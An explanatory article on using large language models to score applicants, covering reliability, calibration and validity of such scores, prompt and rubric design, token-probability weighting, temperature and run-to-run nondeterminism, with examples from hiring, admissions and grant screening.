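# Using large language models to rate people: reliability, calibration, validity and the single score

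## Scores about people and the terms needed to judge them

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in response to written instructions. Organisations that must choose among many people now use LLMs to score them. The organisation gives the model something a person wrote, or a transcript of something they said, with instructions on which qualities to look for, and the model returns a number for each.

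In an invented example, a charity offers a one-year fellowship to people who build software for food banks and shelters. One applicant writes in a 300-word statement that she rebuilt a food bank's volunteer rota after its coordinator left, taught herself enough programming to automate it, and wants to do the same for other charities. The charity pastes the statement into a prompt (the written instructions to the model) and asks for whole-number scores from 1 to 10 for competence, agency (the habit of starting things unprompted) and fit with the fellowship. The model gives her 7 for competence, 8 for agency and 6 for fit.

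The reply does not show whether the model would return the same 7 tomorrow, or whether the charity's own staff would give this applicant a 7. It also does not show whether the number reflects competence at all, or something that often accompanies competence, such as fluent English. Yet such scores look like measurements, and a spreadsheet can quickly sort hundreds of applicants by them.

Scores of this kind are already used in hiring. Castleman, Shen and colleagues report in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organisations screen résumés with general-purpose LLMs without adapting them to the task, and that the recruitment software firm Greenhouse offers a feature that scores applicants against required and "nice-to-have" qualifications. For *Humanless Resources*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in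 early 2026. Both give each applicant a "match score", Manatal as a percentage and Talenteria as a number out of 10. Talenteria also lets recruiters set a threshold below which the software files applicants under "Reject", although the filing did not work correctly in the trial.

Fellowship programmes and universities have also taken up the practice. MATS (2026), which trains AI safety researchers, put about 2,200 applicants through an LLM-graded screen. Virginia Tech used to have two people score every essay, and it received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. According to its *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI reviewer now score each essay on a 12-point scale, a second person steps in if their scores differ by more than two points, and staff make the final decisions.

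The research funder La Caixa uses LLMs to pick out proposals unlikely to succeed, with a fast human review as a safeguard, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a funding call before any person had looked at them. At Virginia Tech, by contrast, an AI score can at most trigger another human reading. After academics protested, CRANE promised to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

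### Prompted graders and trained scoring models

Computers scored essays before chatbots existed, using trained scoring models. People first rate a large set of texts, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the model until its output matches their ratings.

In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) had research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 short essays about activities and jobs and mark whether each one gave evidence of seven personal qualities, including leadership and perseverance. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate language model for each quality, training an existing model further on those judgements, and ran the models on another 306,463 essays. A score from the leadership model has a definite meaning, the estimated likelihood that a rater of this kind would find leadership in the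 essay. The researchers could also check the scores against the human ratings. Across the seven qualities, the correlation between the two (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation) averaged 0.74 for the research assistants and 0.62 for the admissions officers.

All this takes data. *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening* (Keir, Hu and colleagues, 2023) drew on five years of files from 22,258 applicants and used 13,354 of them for training.

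An LLM grader is a general-purpose language model that is prompted to return a score, without being trained on past scores for the task. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) compares this to briefing a human grader, with the prompt supplying context, a task, definitions and the text. Researchers call the procedure zero-shot if the prompt contains no scored examples. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) used zero-shot prompts to have three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They chose this design because LLMs currently enter marking most often through staff who prompt a general-purpose model directly.

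Scoring people with a prompted model spread because it needs no training data. A charity with forty applicants a year will never have three thousand rated essays, and a company that decides it values agency can have agency scores the next day. *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (2025) describes the same advantage but also a drawback, which is that a prompted model's output can vary from one run to the next, unlike a conventional trained model's. The paper measures this variation by having the model score every response ten times.

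A less obvious disadvantage of LLM graders is that they lack a built-in check. Building a trained scoring model requires human ratings, so its makers always have something to compare it with. An LLM grader will produce a score whether or not anyone has ever rated a similar statement, and an organisation can use one for years without learning how the grader's scores compare with those its own staff would give. However, a trained model tends to reproduce the blind spots of the raters it learned from, and it cannot score a quality they never rated.

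In practice, some systems combine a trained scoring model with an LLM. In *Use Case 4*, guidance from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), a model trained on past candidates produces an "Interview Likelihood Score" from 0 to 100, while an LLM only summarises the written material. In *Quantifying Holistic Review* (2025), a study of college admissions, the LLM GPT-4o is instructed to act as an experienced admissions officer and score essays from 1 to 5 for content, language and structure. A trained model then uses the three scores as inputs. Virginia Tech's AI reviewer uses an LLM that the university's researchers trained and validated. Louis Hickman, who leads that team, also co-authored the study by Lira and colleagues. "The AI gave her a 7" can therefore describe quite different procedures, and judging the score requires knowing which one produced it.

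### A working vocabulary

Most of the terms for judging such scores come from educational and psychological testing. An attribute, which testing specialists call a "construct", is the quality of a person that a score should express, such as competence. Nobody can observe competence directly, so raters infer it from what a person has done or written. A rating, such as "competence 7", is the value that one rater gives one person on one attribute.

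A rubric is a set of written criteria for each value on the scale. The charity's prompt had little more than labels. A proper rubric might reserve a 7 in competence for people who have built something that others use. A run is one call to the model with a given prompt and text, so submitting the same prompt and statement three times makes three runs.

The criterion is the later outcome that a score should predict. For the fellowship it might be a supervisor's assessment at the end of the year, or whether the fellow's software is still in use a year after that. The term can be confusing because people also call the lines of a rubric "criteria".

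Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than from the measuring procedure. When five hundred applicants receive different scores, the spread partly reflects the applicants and partly reflects random variation between runs, the wording of the prompt or the choice of model. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American testing standards, treats variation among qualified raters as a source of error. By that reasoning, if a score changes when the charity swaps one suitable LLM for another, that change is also error.

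Calibration is the match between a score's value and what people take it to mean. That meaning may be a rating on a human scale (would the staff also give this person a 7?) or the frequency of an outcome (do about seven in ten people with this score complete the fellowship?). Test developers also use the word for several technical procedures. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) includes training human scorers until they agree.

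Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. A number or a model therefore cannot be valid apart from its use, and NCME asks for separate evidence for each interpretation that users intend. For résumé screening, Castleman and colleagues reduce validity to two requirements, that the result respond to qualifications that matter for the job and that it not respond to irrelevant characteristics.

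### Four imaginary graders

A grader can have one of these three properties and lack another. Suppose someone knew the true competence of five applicants, which in practice nobody does, and sent their statements to four graders. The constant grader always returns 7. The erratic grader is right on average but can be far off on any single run. The generous grader ranks the applicants correctly but scores each one two points too high. The polish grader gives steady, well-spread scores that depend on how well the statement is written.

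| Applicant | True competence | Constant | Erratic, run 1 | Erratic, run 2 | Generous | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fellowship applicant | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

The fellowship applicant can get her 7 from any of the four, and in this example her true level is 5.

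Juan Espinoza, the vice provost in charge of enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Fortune (2025) that AI, unlike people, does not get tired and "is consistent". A grader that gives every applicant the same score is perfectly consistent, but its scores are worthless because they cannot reflect any differences between applicants. Real graders' scores can also bunch together. Thelwall and colleagues compared scores from six downloadable LLMs with those of human reviewers for 2,267 British grant applications. On the reviewers' six-point scale, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was a little over 0.8 for the human scores and about 0.3 for the best-performing model's, though averaging ten runs per proposal will itself have narrowed the model's spread.

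The erratic grader ranks the applicant second of five on one run and fourth on the next, so her score on a single run is weak evidence. Testing specialists call this random error, and it is easy to fix by averaging enough runs for the errors to cancel. Privacy International found something similar on Talenteria, where the same CV received scores from 5.5 to 7.23 for the same legal post. The group later set a rejection threshold of 6, which falls inside that range. Repetition alone could not show whether those scores were right on average.

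The generous grader has perfect reliability and poor calibration. If the charity wants its two best applicants, it will correctly choose E and D. If it admits everyone who scores 6 or more, four people pass when only two should. Subtracting two points would fix this systematic error, but someone would first have to discover it by comparing the scores with trustworthy ones. Thelwall and colleagues found that every model they tried scored proposals higher on average than the reviewers did, but they set this aside, arguing that funders need only the order. Their models were not very good at the order either. The best model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers. The average correlation between reviewers was only 0.24, so the reviewers' scores were not a firm standard for judging the models.

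The polish grader is the most likely to pass an inspection. Its scores repeat exactly and run from 3 to 9, yet their correlation with true competence in the table is 0.04. D, who is good at the work but writes badly, gets a 4, while B, the weakest of the five, gets a 9. Neither more runs nor subtraction can correct these scores. This fault is called construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that the scores vary because of something other than the attribute being measured. A publisher hiring copy-editors might find the same scores quite useful, which is why validity has to be judged for a particular use. Corsi and colleagues report a milder case, in which all three models' marks followed linguistic features of the assignments more strongly than human marks did. It is milder because an essay mark should at least partly reward good writing, which is a much smaller part of competence at building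 software.

The faults also differ in how hard they are to find. The charity can spot the constant grader by glancing down a column of 7s, and the erratic one by running the ratings a second time. It needs ratings from its own staff to catch the generous grader. Even those may not reveal the polish grader, since busy staff can also be swayed by good prose. Catching it takes evidence of competence from outside the statement, such as a work test or a record of how earlier fellows did.

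### Order and distance

Saying that a grader is "two points too high" assumes that a point is the same size everywhere on the scale. This is true of an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, where the step from 3 to 4 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 7 to 8. An ordinal scale gives only the order, as with finishing positions in a race, where the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second and the runner-up may have beaten the next runner by a minute.

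At best, ratings from 1 to 10 can safely be treated as ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distances between scores. A rubric for competence might require a programming course for a 3, building a tool for one's own use for a 4, building one that other people use for a 7, and keeping such a tool running for a year for an 8. Each step is upwards, but nothing in the wording makes the step from 7 to 8 equal to the step from 3 to 4, and no arithmetic on the scores can make them equal.

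The values on an ordinal scale can be relabelled in any way that keeps their order, but relabelling can change which applicant has the higher average. Suppose two members of staff rate two applicants, giving the first 7 and 7 and the second 4 and 9. The first applicant is ahead, with an average of 7 against 6.5. If people at the top level, 9, really are far better than those at 7, one could change the 9 to 12 and leave the 4 and the 7 as they are. The second applicant would then average 8 and move ahead, although the raters' judgements had not changed.

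Thelwall and colleagues average the scores from repeated runs. If a proposal gets a 4 four times and a 5 once, they take its average of 4.2 as a hint that it is slightly better than a plain 4. That conclusion holds whatever numbers are used for the scores, as long as their order is kept, because no run fell below 4 and one rose above it. But a proposal with scores of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 also averages 4.2, and treating the two proposals as equal assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. This assumption does no harm when one applicant scores at least as high as another in every run, but in closer cases it can decide who gets the place.

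The charity also cannot conclude from its three numbers that the applicant has more agency than competence. The 8 for agency and the 7 for competence are on different scales, each with its own rubric or none, so the one-point difference between them does not measure anything.

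## How a prompt turns a text about a person into an integer

The charity's prompt contained little more than three labels and a scale. A full scoring prompt can also give the model a role, define the attribute, describe what merits each score, and specify the order and format of the reply. Purdue University used such a prompt to score about 1,200 statements of purpose for its 2026 summer research programme. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) includes the full prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each statement from 0 to 3 on six qualities, including initiative, which is close to what the charity means by agency.

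### The parts of the prompt

The role is an opening such as "You are an academic expert", which Thelwall and Yang used in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) to score journal articles. Purdue's prompt has no role. A carelessly chosen role can conflict with the rest of the prompt. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), Huynh, Shelby and colleagues point out that earlier researchers told models to act as English teachers when scoring a well-known collection of school essays, although the guidelines for part of that collection said that raters should not be teachers.

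The definition specifies which meaning of a word the model should use when scoring. "Leadership", for example, has a special meaning in schools, as Rubin and Grissom (2026) note in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, and a model without a definition will use the general one.

Anchors are the descriptions attached to the values. Purdue's 2024 rubric, written for human readers, gave the top mark for initiative only to applicants who showed "resourcefulness and determination". The 2026 rubric gives 0 to applicants who mention only coursework and 1 to those with one activity beyond it. Applicants who actively look for opportunities, for example through competitive applications, get 2, and those who look outside their own institution get 3. Aggarwal and colleagues say the model did substantially better with observable behaviour than with impressions, but give no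 figure for the gain.

The new anchors are easier to check but define the attribute more narrowly. A student at a small college could earn the top mark with a self-driven project under the 2024 version, but can earn it only by looking outside the college under the 2026 version.

The model's evidence is the text that the organisation pastes into the prompt. Purdue's prompt required the model to support each score with quotations and to name both strengths and weaknesses. Aggarwal and colleagues call the quotations their most valuable design choice, because the programme coordinator could check a cited sentence instead of rereading the applicant's whole statement. A quotation proves only that the applicant wrote the sentence, not that the events it describes took place.

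The order of reasons and score matters because an LLM writes its reply from left to right. *BoRP* (2026) includes a prompt for rating chatbot replies that tells the model to formulate a rationale and base the score on it, but the required format puts the score first. Unless the model has already done hidden reasoning, the rationale can only justify a score it has already given.

The output format lets software find the score. Purdue asked for JSON, a structured text format, and allowed fractions for borderline cases. Current models rarely get the format wrong. Rubin and Grissom tried six models and got correctly formatted scores in 96% of attempts on written answers and 99% on interview answers.

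For agency, the bare version of a prompt might read:

> Rate this applicant's agency from 1 to 10. Reply with a whole number.

An anchored version might read:

> You are screening applicants for a one-year fellowship for people who build software for food banks and shelters. Score the applicant's agency, meaning the habit of starting things unprompted. Use only what the statement says the applicant did.
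>
> - 1–2: did only what others assigned
> - 3–4: had an idea but reported no action on it
> - 5–6: started something unprompted, but did not finish it or was its only user
> - 7–8: started something unprompted that other people now use
> - 9–10: more than once, started something unprompted that other people now use
>
> Quote the sentences that count for and against the applicant. Then give the score as a whole number on the last line.

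The fellowship applicant's 8 came from something like the bare prompt. Her statement says she rebuilt the rota after the coordinator left, but not whether anyone asked her to, and the anchored prompt requires that nobody did for a 7 or 8. With the bare prompt, the model can score her as if either were true without the charity noticing. The anchored prompt still doesn't distinguish a 7 from an 8. Ten different descriptions would fix this, but few people could write ten that a reader can tell apart, and Purdue used only four.

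### From the text to a distribution of scores

LLMs write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Where the reply has reached the place for the score, nearly all the probability usually falls on the numbers of the scale. Rescaled so that they add up to 1, these probabilities are the score distribution. (Some models write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, so software that looks only at the first token can mistake a 10 for a 1.)

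Thelwall and Yang asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to score a journal article on the four-point scale of Britain's national research assessment. The model assigned a probability of 0.9968 to a 3, 0.0032 to a 2 and 0.00005 to a 4, and its reply was only the number 3.

Software then picks one token, either by always taking the likeliest or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities used in the draw. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. At any other temperature *T* above 0, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 6, 7 and 8. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.11, 0.66 and 0.24, so the 7 comes up more often. At temperature 2 they become about 0.26, 0.42 and 0.32. Temperature 0 means always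 taking the likeliest score.

Studies use different temperatures. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, set the temperature to 0 so that others could reproduce their scores. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) used a temperature of 1 for GPT-4.1 and ran each answer ten times. Many reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, do not accept a temperature of 0. With GPT-5-mini, one of these models, the same study fixed the amount of reasoning and the length of the reply instead.

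A single integer conceals most of the distribution. Suppose the charity scores two new applicants, A and B, for competence.

| Applicant | p(5) | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 | 6.4 |

At temperature 0 the charity sees a 7 for both. The expected score separates them. It is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

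E = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*)

The probability-weighted mean is 6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1 for A and 5 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.6 = 6.4 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that, in general, taking the most likely score loses information because it maps different distributions to the same number. Drawing one score at random for each person at temperature 1 does not solve the problem either, since B would beat A 12% of the time and tie 34% of the time.

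An expected score, like other averages of ratings, normally treats the steps between scores as equal. Here A has the higher expected score however large each step is, because A is more likely to score at least 6, at least 7 and at least 8.

The 0.5 in the table describes how often this model would write 7 about this text, not the probability that A's competence really is a 7. Thelwall and Yang found that the token probabilities closely, though not exactly, matched the scores from repeated requests.

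### Probability-weighted scores since G-Eval

G-Eval, a method Liu and colleagues published in 2023 for grading machine-written text, brought the expected score into wide use. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model first writes out the evaluation steps. The software then takes the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and computes the average score, weighted by those probabilities. Hsiao's *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues wanted finer scores because the models' whole-number ratings clustered on a few values, which weakened their rank correlation with human ratings.

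Later tests mostly supported using the mean of the model's score distribution instead of its most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each reply separately without reasoning first, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%.

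Thelwall and Yang found a smaller gain. They scored 96,800 articles, and weighting by token probabilities slightly improved the correlation with the average quality rating of each author's department. Asking the model outright for the percentage chance of each score made the results much worse. More than half of those replies gave the same four figures (10, 20, 40 and 30%).

The method was still in use in 2026, when *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* applied it to second-language essays, with a separate prompt for each aspect of language. But it needs access to token probabilities, and that access is disappearing. Hsiao reports that Anthropic's Claude models never supplied the probabilities and that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro, which left OpenAI's GPT as the only one of the three families that still did.

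Hsiao also found that stated confidence, which had failed on older models, now works. Hsiao warned the model that it had been overconfident and had it argue both sides before giving a true-or-false judgement with a confidence from 0 to 100. On recent GPT models, these scores held up better than G-Eval's on the more subjective tasks. This does not contradict Thelwall and Yang, who used a small model from 2024 and asked for four percentages at once, but it does mean that advice about scoring prompts goes out of date as models change. Hsiao's tests covered summaries, factual claims and chatbot replies, so they are not direct evidence about rating applicants.

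*JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting LLM scores state at least the scale's range, the rule for extracting the score, and whether expected scores came from token probabilities or the written replies. Readers can't learn any of this from a spreadsheet column headed "competence".

### Reasoning before the score

If the model writes its reasons before the score, the probabilities at the final token no longer show how uncertain the score is. Suppose that in half of all runs the model treats the fellowship applicant's rota as her own idea and gives her an 8 for agency. In the other half it notes that someone may have asked her to do it, and gives her a 6. The probability of the chosen number at the last token of any one run may be 0.99, even though the scores across runs are split evenly between 6 and 8.

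*G-VEval* (2024) expresses this as a formula. The probability of a score is the sum, over all the lines of reasoning *r* that the model might write, of the probability of that reasoning times the probability of the score given that reasoning:

*p*(*k*) = Σ *p*(*r*) · *p*(*k* | *r*)

A single run follows one line of reasoning, so it shows only one term of the sum. This does no harm if every line of reasoning leads to about the same score, as *G-VEval* found with image and video captions, but statements about people can be read in more ways.

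Wang and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, with the scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The mean score was also more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. An organisation rating applicants may still need the reasons to check the score, and reasoning models produce them anyway. The practical substitute for token probabilities is to run the whole prompt several times and average the scores, which samples the reasoning as well as the number. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) used about 100 outputs for each text, and Rubin and Grissom found that ten were enough for stable averages.

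### Examples and agreement with human scorers

Purdue's prompt also contained examples. The programme coordinator scored about three statements at each of three levels, and the team adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched the coordinator's. The team did not formally compare the model with human scorers on other statements, so the match on about nine statements used for tuning is weak evidence of how well the model scored the remaining 1,200.

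The run took 4.6 hours and cost $25. The coordinator then went through the applicants in order of total score and finished in about four hours. Aggarwal and colleagues stress that the model's scores never shortlisted anyone directly, but the coordinator spent an average of about 12 seconds on each of the 1,200 applicants, less than the 14 seconds the model took. If the coordinator spent longer on those at the top, those at the bottom got even less. The team had also scored the statements with GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and the three models' totals differed most for the low-scoring applicants, whom the coordinator reached last. The gap averaged four points or more for applicants with totals below 10 out of 18, and about two points or less for those above 13.

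Rubin and Grissom made the formal comparison that Purdue left out. Their subjects were aspiring school principals in Tennessee, who wrote about choosing between two teaching candidates and answered an interview question about hiring. The written answers averaged 49 words and the interview transcripts 253. Six models scored 141 written and 93 interview answers, ten times each. Rubin and Grissom gave the models the rubric alone, the rubric with examples, or both plus a step-by-step explanation of each example's score. They measured agreement with the average human score by the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

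| What the scorers judged | GPT-5, rubric only | GPT-5, explained examples | Amazon Nova Lite, rubric only | Amazon Nova Lite, explained examples | Human scorers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written: strength of reasoning | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Written: preferred candidate | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Written: hiring priorities | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
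| Interview: reasoning, in four items | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Interview: hiring priorities | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Including examples with explanations in the prompt helped weak models most and strong ones only a little. The kind of question mattered more. Models could tell almost perfectly which candidate a person preferred, but they agreed with people much less on how convincing a written argument was. Rating competence, agency or fit is more like judging how convincing an argument is.

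The comparison with the last column favors the models. Their figures compare an average of ten runs with an average of several people's scores, while the last column is based on single human scores, which contain more random error. Rubin and Grissom also leave open whether the human scores measured skill in hiring.

### One rubric or several items

A RAND study suggests caution about breaking a vague attribute into smaller questions. For agency, these might be whether the applicant started something, whether anyone asked for it and whether other people use it. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of prompting five models, none of them a reasoning model, on school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and chatbot replies to harmful requests. The simplest method, one call with the whole rubric, usually came closest to the expert scores, and they recommend it as the default.

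On the essays, GPT-4o's average error, rescaled to make different scales comparable, was 0.119 with a single rubric and 0.155 when the researchers split the rubric into weighted criteria. GPT-4.1's error was nearly the same with both methods, at 0.134 and 0.136. The headline result, a cut in average error of 9 to 25 percentage points with the single rubric, comes from a comparison with weaker models that also used a single rubric, so it does not show that a single rubric beats a split one.

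Part of the split version's failure may come from the weights given to the criteria rather than from the splitting itself. Dev and colleagues chose the weights with the help of 85 artificial essays. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, a version with two criteria and three sub-criteria under each had an error of about 0.09 on the artificial essays and 0.14 on the real ones. The experts had also given each essay one overall mark, so the split method had to use separate scores to reproduce a judgement that the experts had not divided into criteria.

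A simpler form of splitting, having the model check a list of required points one at a time, did help some weaker models. On the biology answers, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.120 to 0.144, but that increase could be due to chance.

Rubin and Grissom's interview results suggest the opposite. For the written answers, one item covered how strong and convincing the reasoning was, and GPT-5 with the rubric alone reached 0.60. For the interviews, they replaced it with four narrower items, such as whether the speaker used several sources of evidence about candidates, and GPT-5 reached 0.80. But the interview answers were also five times as long, so the narrower items may not explain all of the improvement.

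Huynh and colleagues tested rubric changes on essays and found no consistent benefit from splitting the rubric into separate criteria. Adding examples and context to those criteria raised GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on the ideas in one set of essays from 0.47 to 0.55. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the same change did not improve agreement on ideas and slightly lowered agreement on organisation.

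The better argument for splitting a score into criteria is that it makes errors visible, since on this evidence it does not dependably bring the score closer to an overall human judgement. In *Autorubric* (2026), a grader caught 70% of one kind of fault in chatbot replies and only 14% of another, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) checked 103 criteria for scoring students' answers. On 91 of them, replacing one human rater with the best LLM did not lower agreement within the group of raters, and summing the criteria evened out the differences between the criteria.

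The charity could therefore keep one anchored rubric for agency and ask separately for facts its staff can check, such as whether anyone asked the applicant to rebuild the rota. If that information isn't in the statement, "not stated" is a more useful answer than an 8.

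## Whether the same application gets the same score twice

In June 2026 Dan Kinsky, author of the blog Dan Unparsed, ran the same résumé 100 times through a free screening program from HackerRank, a company that sells programming tests to employers. The scores ranged from 66 to 99. According to Sullivan's *The HackerRank Open-Source ATS Didn't Have a Bug* (ATS means applicant tracking system), an employer with a cut-off of 85 would have rejected this résumé 65% of the time.

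HackerRank describes the output of its program *Hiring Agent* as a "fair, explainable evaluation". An LLM first extracts the facts from the résumé in six calls. The program then looks up the applicant's public code, and the LLM scores everything together. Pinggy's *HackerRank Open-Sourced Its ATS* (2026) gives the defaults as gemma3:4b, a very small Google model, and a temperature of 0.1. Kinsky's first four runs gave scores of 90, 74, 88 and 83.

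The technical skills score was 8 out of 10 in 98 of the 100 runs, and the experience score was 25 out of 25 in all of them. Nearly all the variation in the total therefore came from the ratings of open-source work and personal projects, which make up 65% of it. The model can score skills mostly by checking whether the résumé lists them, but to score a project it has to judge whether the project is complex.

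When Kinsky switched from the small default model to a stronger one, the scores varied less but were lower. The résumé failed a cut-off of 60 in 28% of runs, although the default model had never scored it below 66. Pinggy also found six scores that someone had logged in the program's issue tracker, from runs with the temperature turned down: 27, 34, 32, 34, 34 and 30.

A test with one résumé cannot establish Sullivan's conclusion that a score this unstable has no reliability at all. Reliability compares the variation between runs with the differences between people, and this test included only one person. The scores in the issue tracker don't overlap with Kinsky's, so the program may still separate a strong résumé from a weak one. Kinsky measured the program's repeatability, which is how closely its scores agree when the same model gets the same prompt and text again.

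### Why identical requests get different scores

Most of the variation usually comes from sampling. Even at a temperature of 0.1, the model sometimes picks a token other than the most likely one. A token half as likely as the top one comes up about once in a thousand draws, but if the two have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.50 before temperature scaling, the less likely one comes up about a quarter of the time. A few such near-ties are likely across several calls with many tokens each, and Pinggy points out that a small difference in what an early call extracts can carry over into the evaluation.

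A temperature of 0 removes the random draw, but scores can still differ because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. A computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, because rounding drops the 0.1 from the first sum, but it gives 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) showed that the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. The differences therefore don't come mainly from graphics chips doing many sums at once and finishing them in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation.

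The main cause is batching. Providers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size varies with how busy the service is, a point the programmer Simon Willison (2025) stresses in quoting the post. *LLM-42* (2026) traces how the resulting tiny numerical differences spread through the model's calculations until they change a token. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), this can only happen where the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely.

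For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. After the company made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Most organisations can't do this because they rent their models from a provider. Some services let customers fix the "seed" that starts the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed makes only the sampling repeatable and doesn't remove the numerical differences.

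When a 6 and a 7 are nearly tied, the number of other people using the service can change which score the fellowship applicant gets. If the model writes its reasons first, the number of users can also change the score by changing which of two nearly tied words the model picks early in those reasons.

The amount of variation that remains at temperature 0 depends on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models repeatedly choose the better of two chatbot answers. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's choices and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's majority choice for the same pair. At temperature 0, these shares fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs came from using a temperature of 0.7, depending on the model. One of the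 11 models gave identical scores on every run at temperature 0.

An organisation may not control the temperature. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined software that Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes for testing AI systems. The software didn't set a temperature for its LLM grader, so the provider used its default of 1, and on borderline items up to about half of the pass-or-fail verdicts differed across 20 runs. At temperature 0, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs. Anthropic has since removed the setting from Claude Opus 4.7, and the model ignores any value a customer sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A charity that set the temperature to 0 in its software a year ago may therefore no longer be getting that setting.

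### Agreement and reliability

The simplest measure of repeatability is percentage agreement, the share of applicants who get the same score in both runs. It is easy to understand but can be very misleading when a grader uses few of the available scores.

Suppose a grader scores 100 applicants twice. In the first run it gives five of them an 8 and everyone else a 7. In the second run it again gives five 8s, but to five different people. Ninety applicants got the same score twice, so agreement is 90%, even though no applicant got an 8 both times. Assigning the five 8s at random in each run would produce 90.5% agreement on average.

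Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement to expect by chance, given how often each score appears:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the example, it is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A version of alpha for ordered scores counts a three-point difference as a larger disagreement than a one-point difference. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement. Kappa, another common measure, also corrects for chance.

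The intraclass correlation measures reliability more directly. In its simplest form it divides the variance between applicants (the square of the standard deviation) by the total variance:

reliability = variance between applicants ÷ (variance between applicants + variance between runs)

A grader can have low percentage agreement but high reliability. For example, a grader whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 might repeat its exact score for only 40% of applicants and be one point off for the rest. Its reliability would be about 0.90, because one-point changes are small compared with the differences between applicants.

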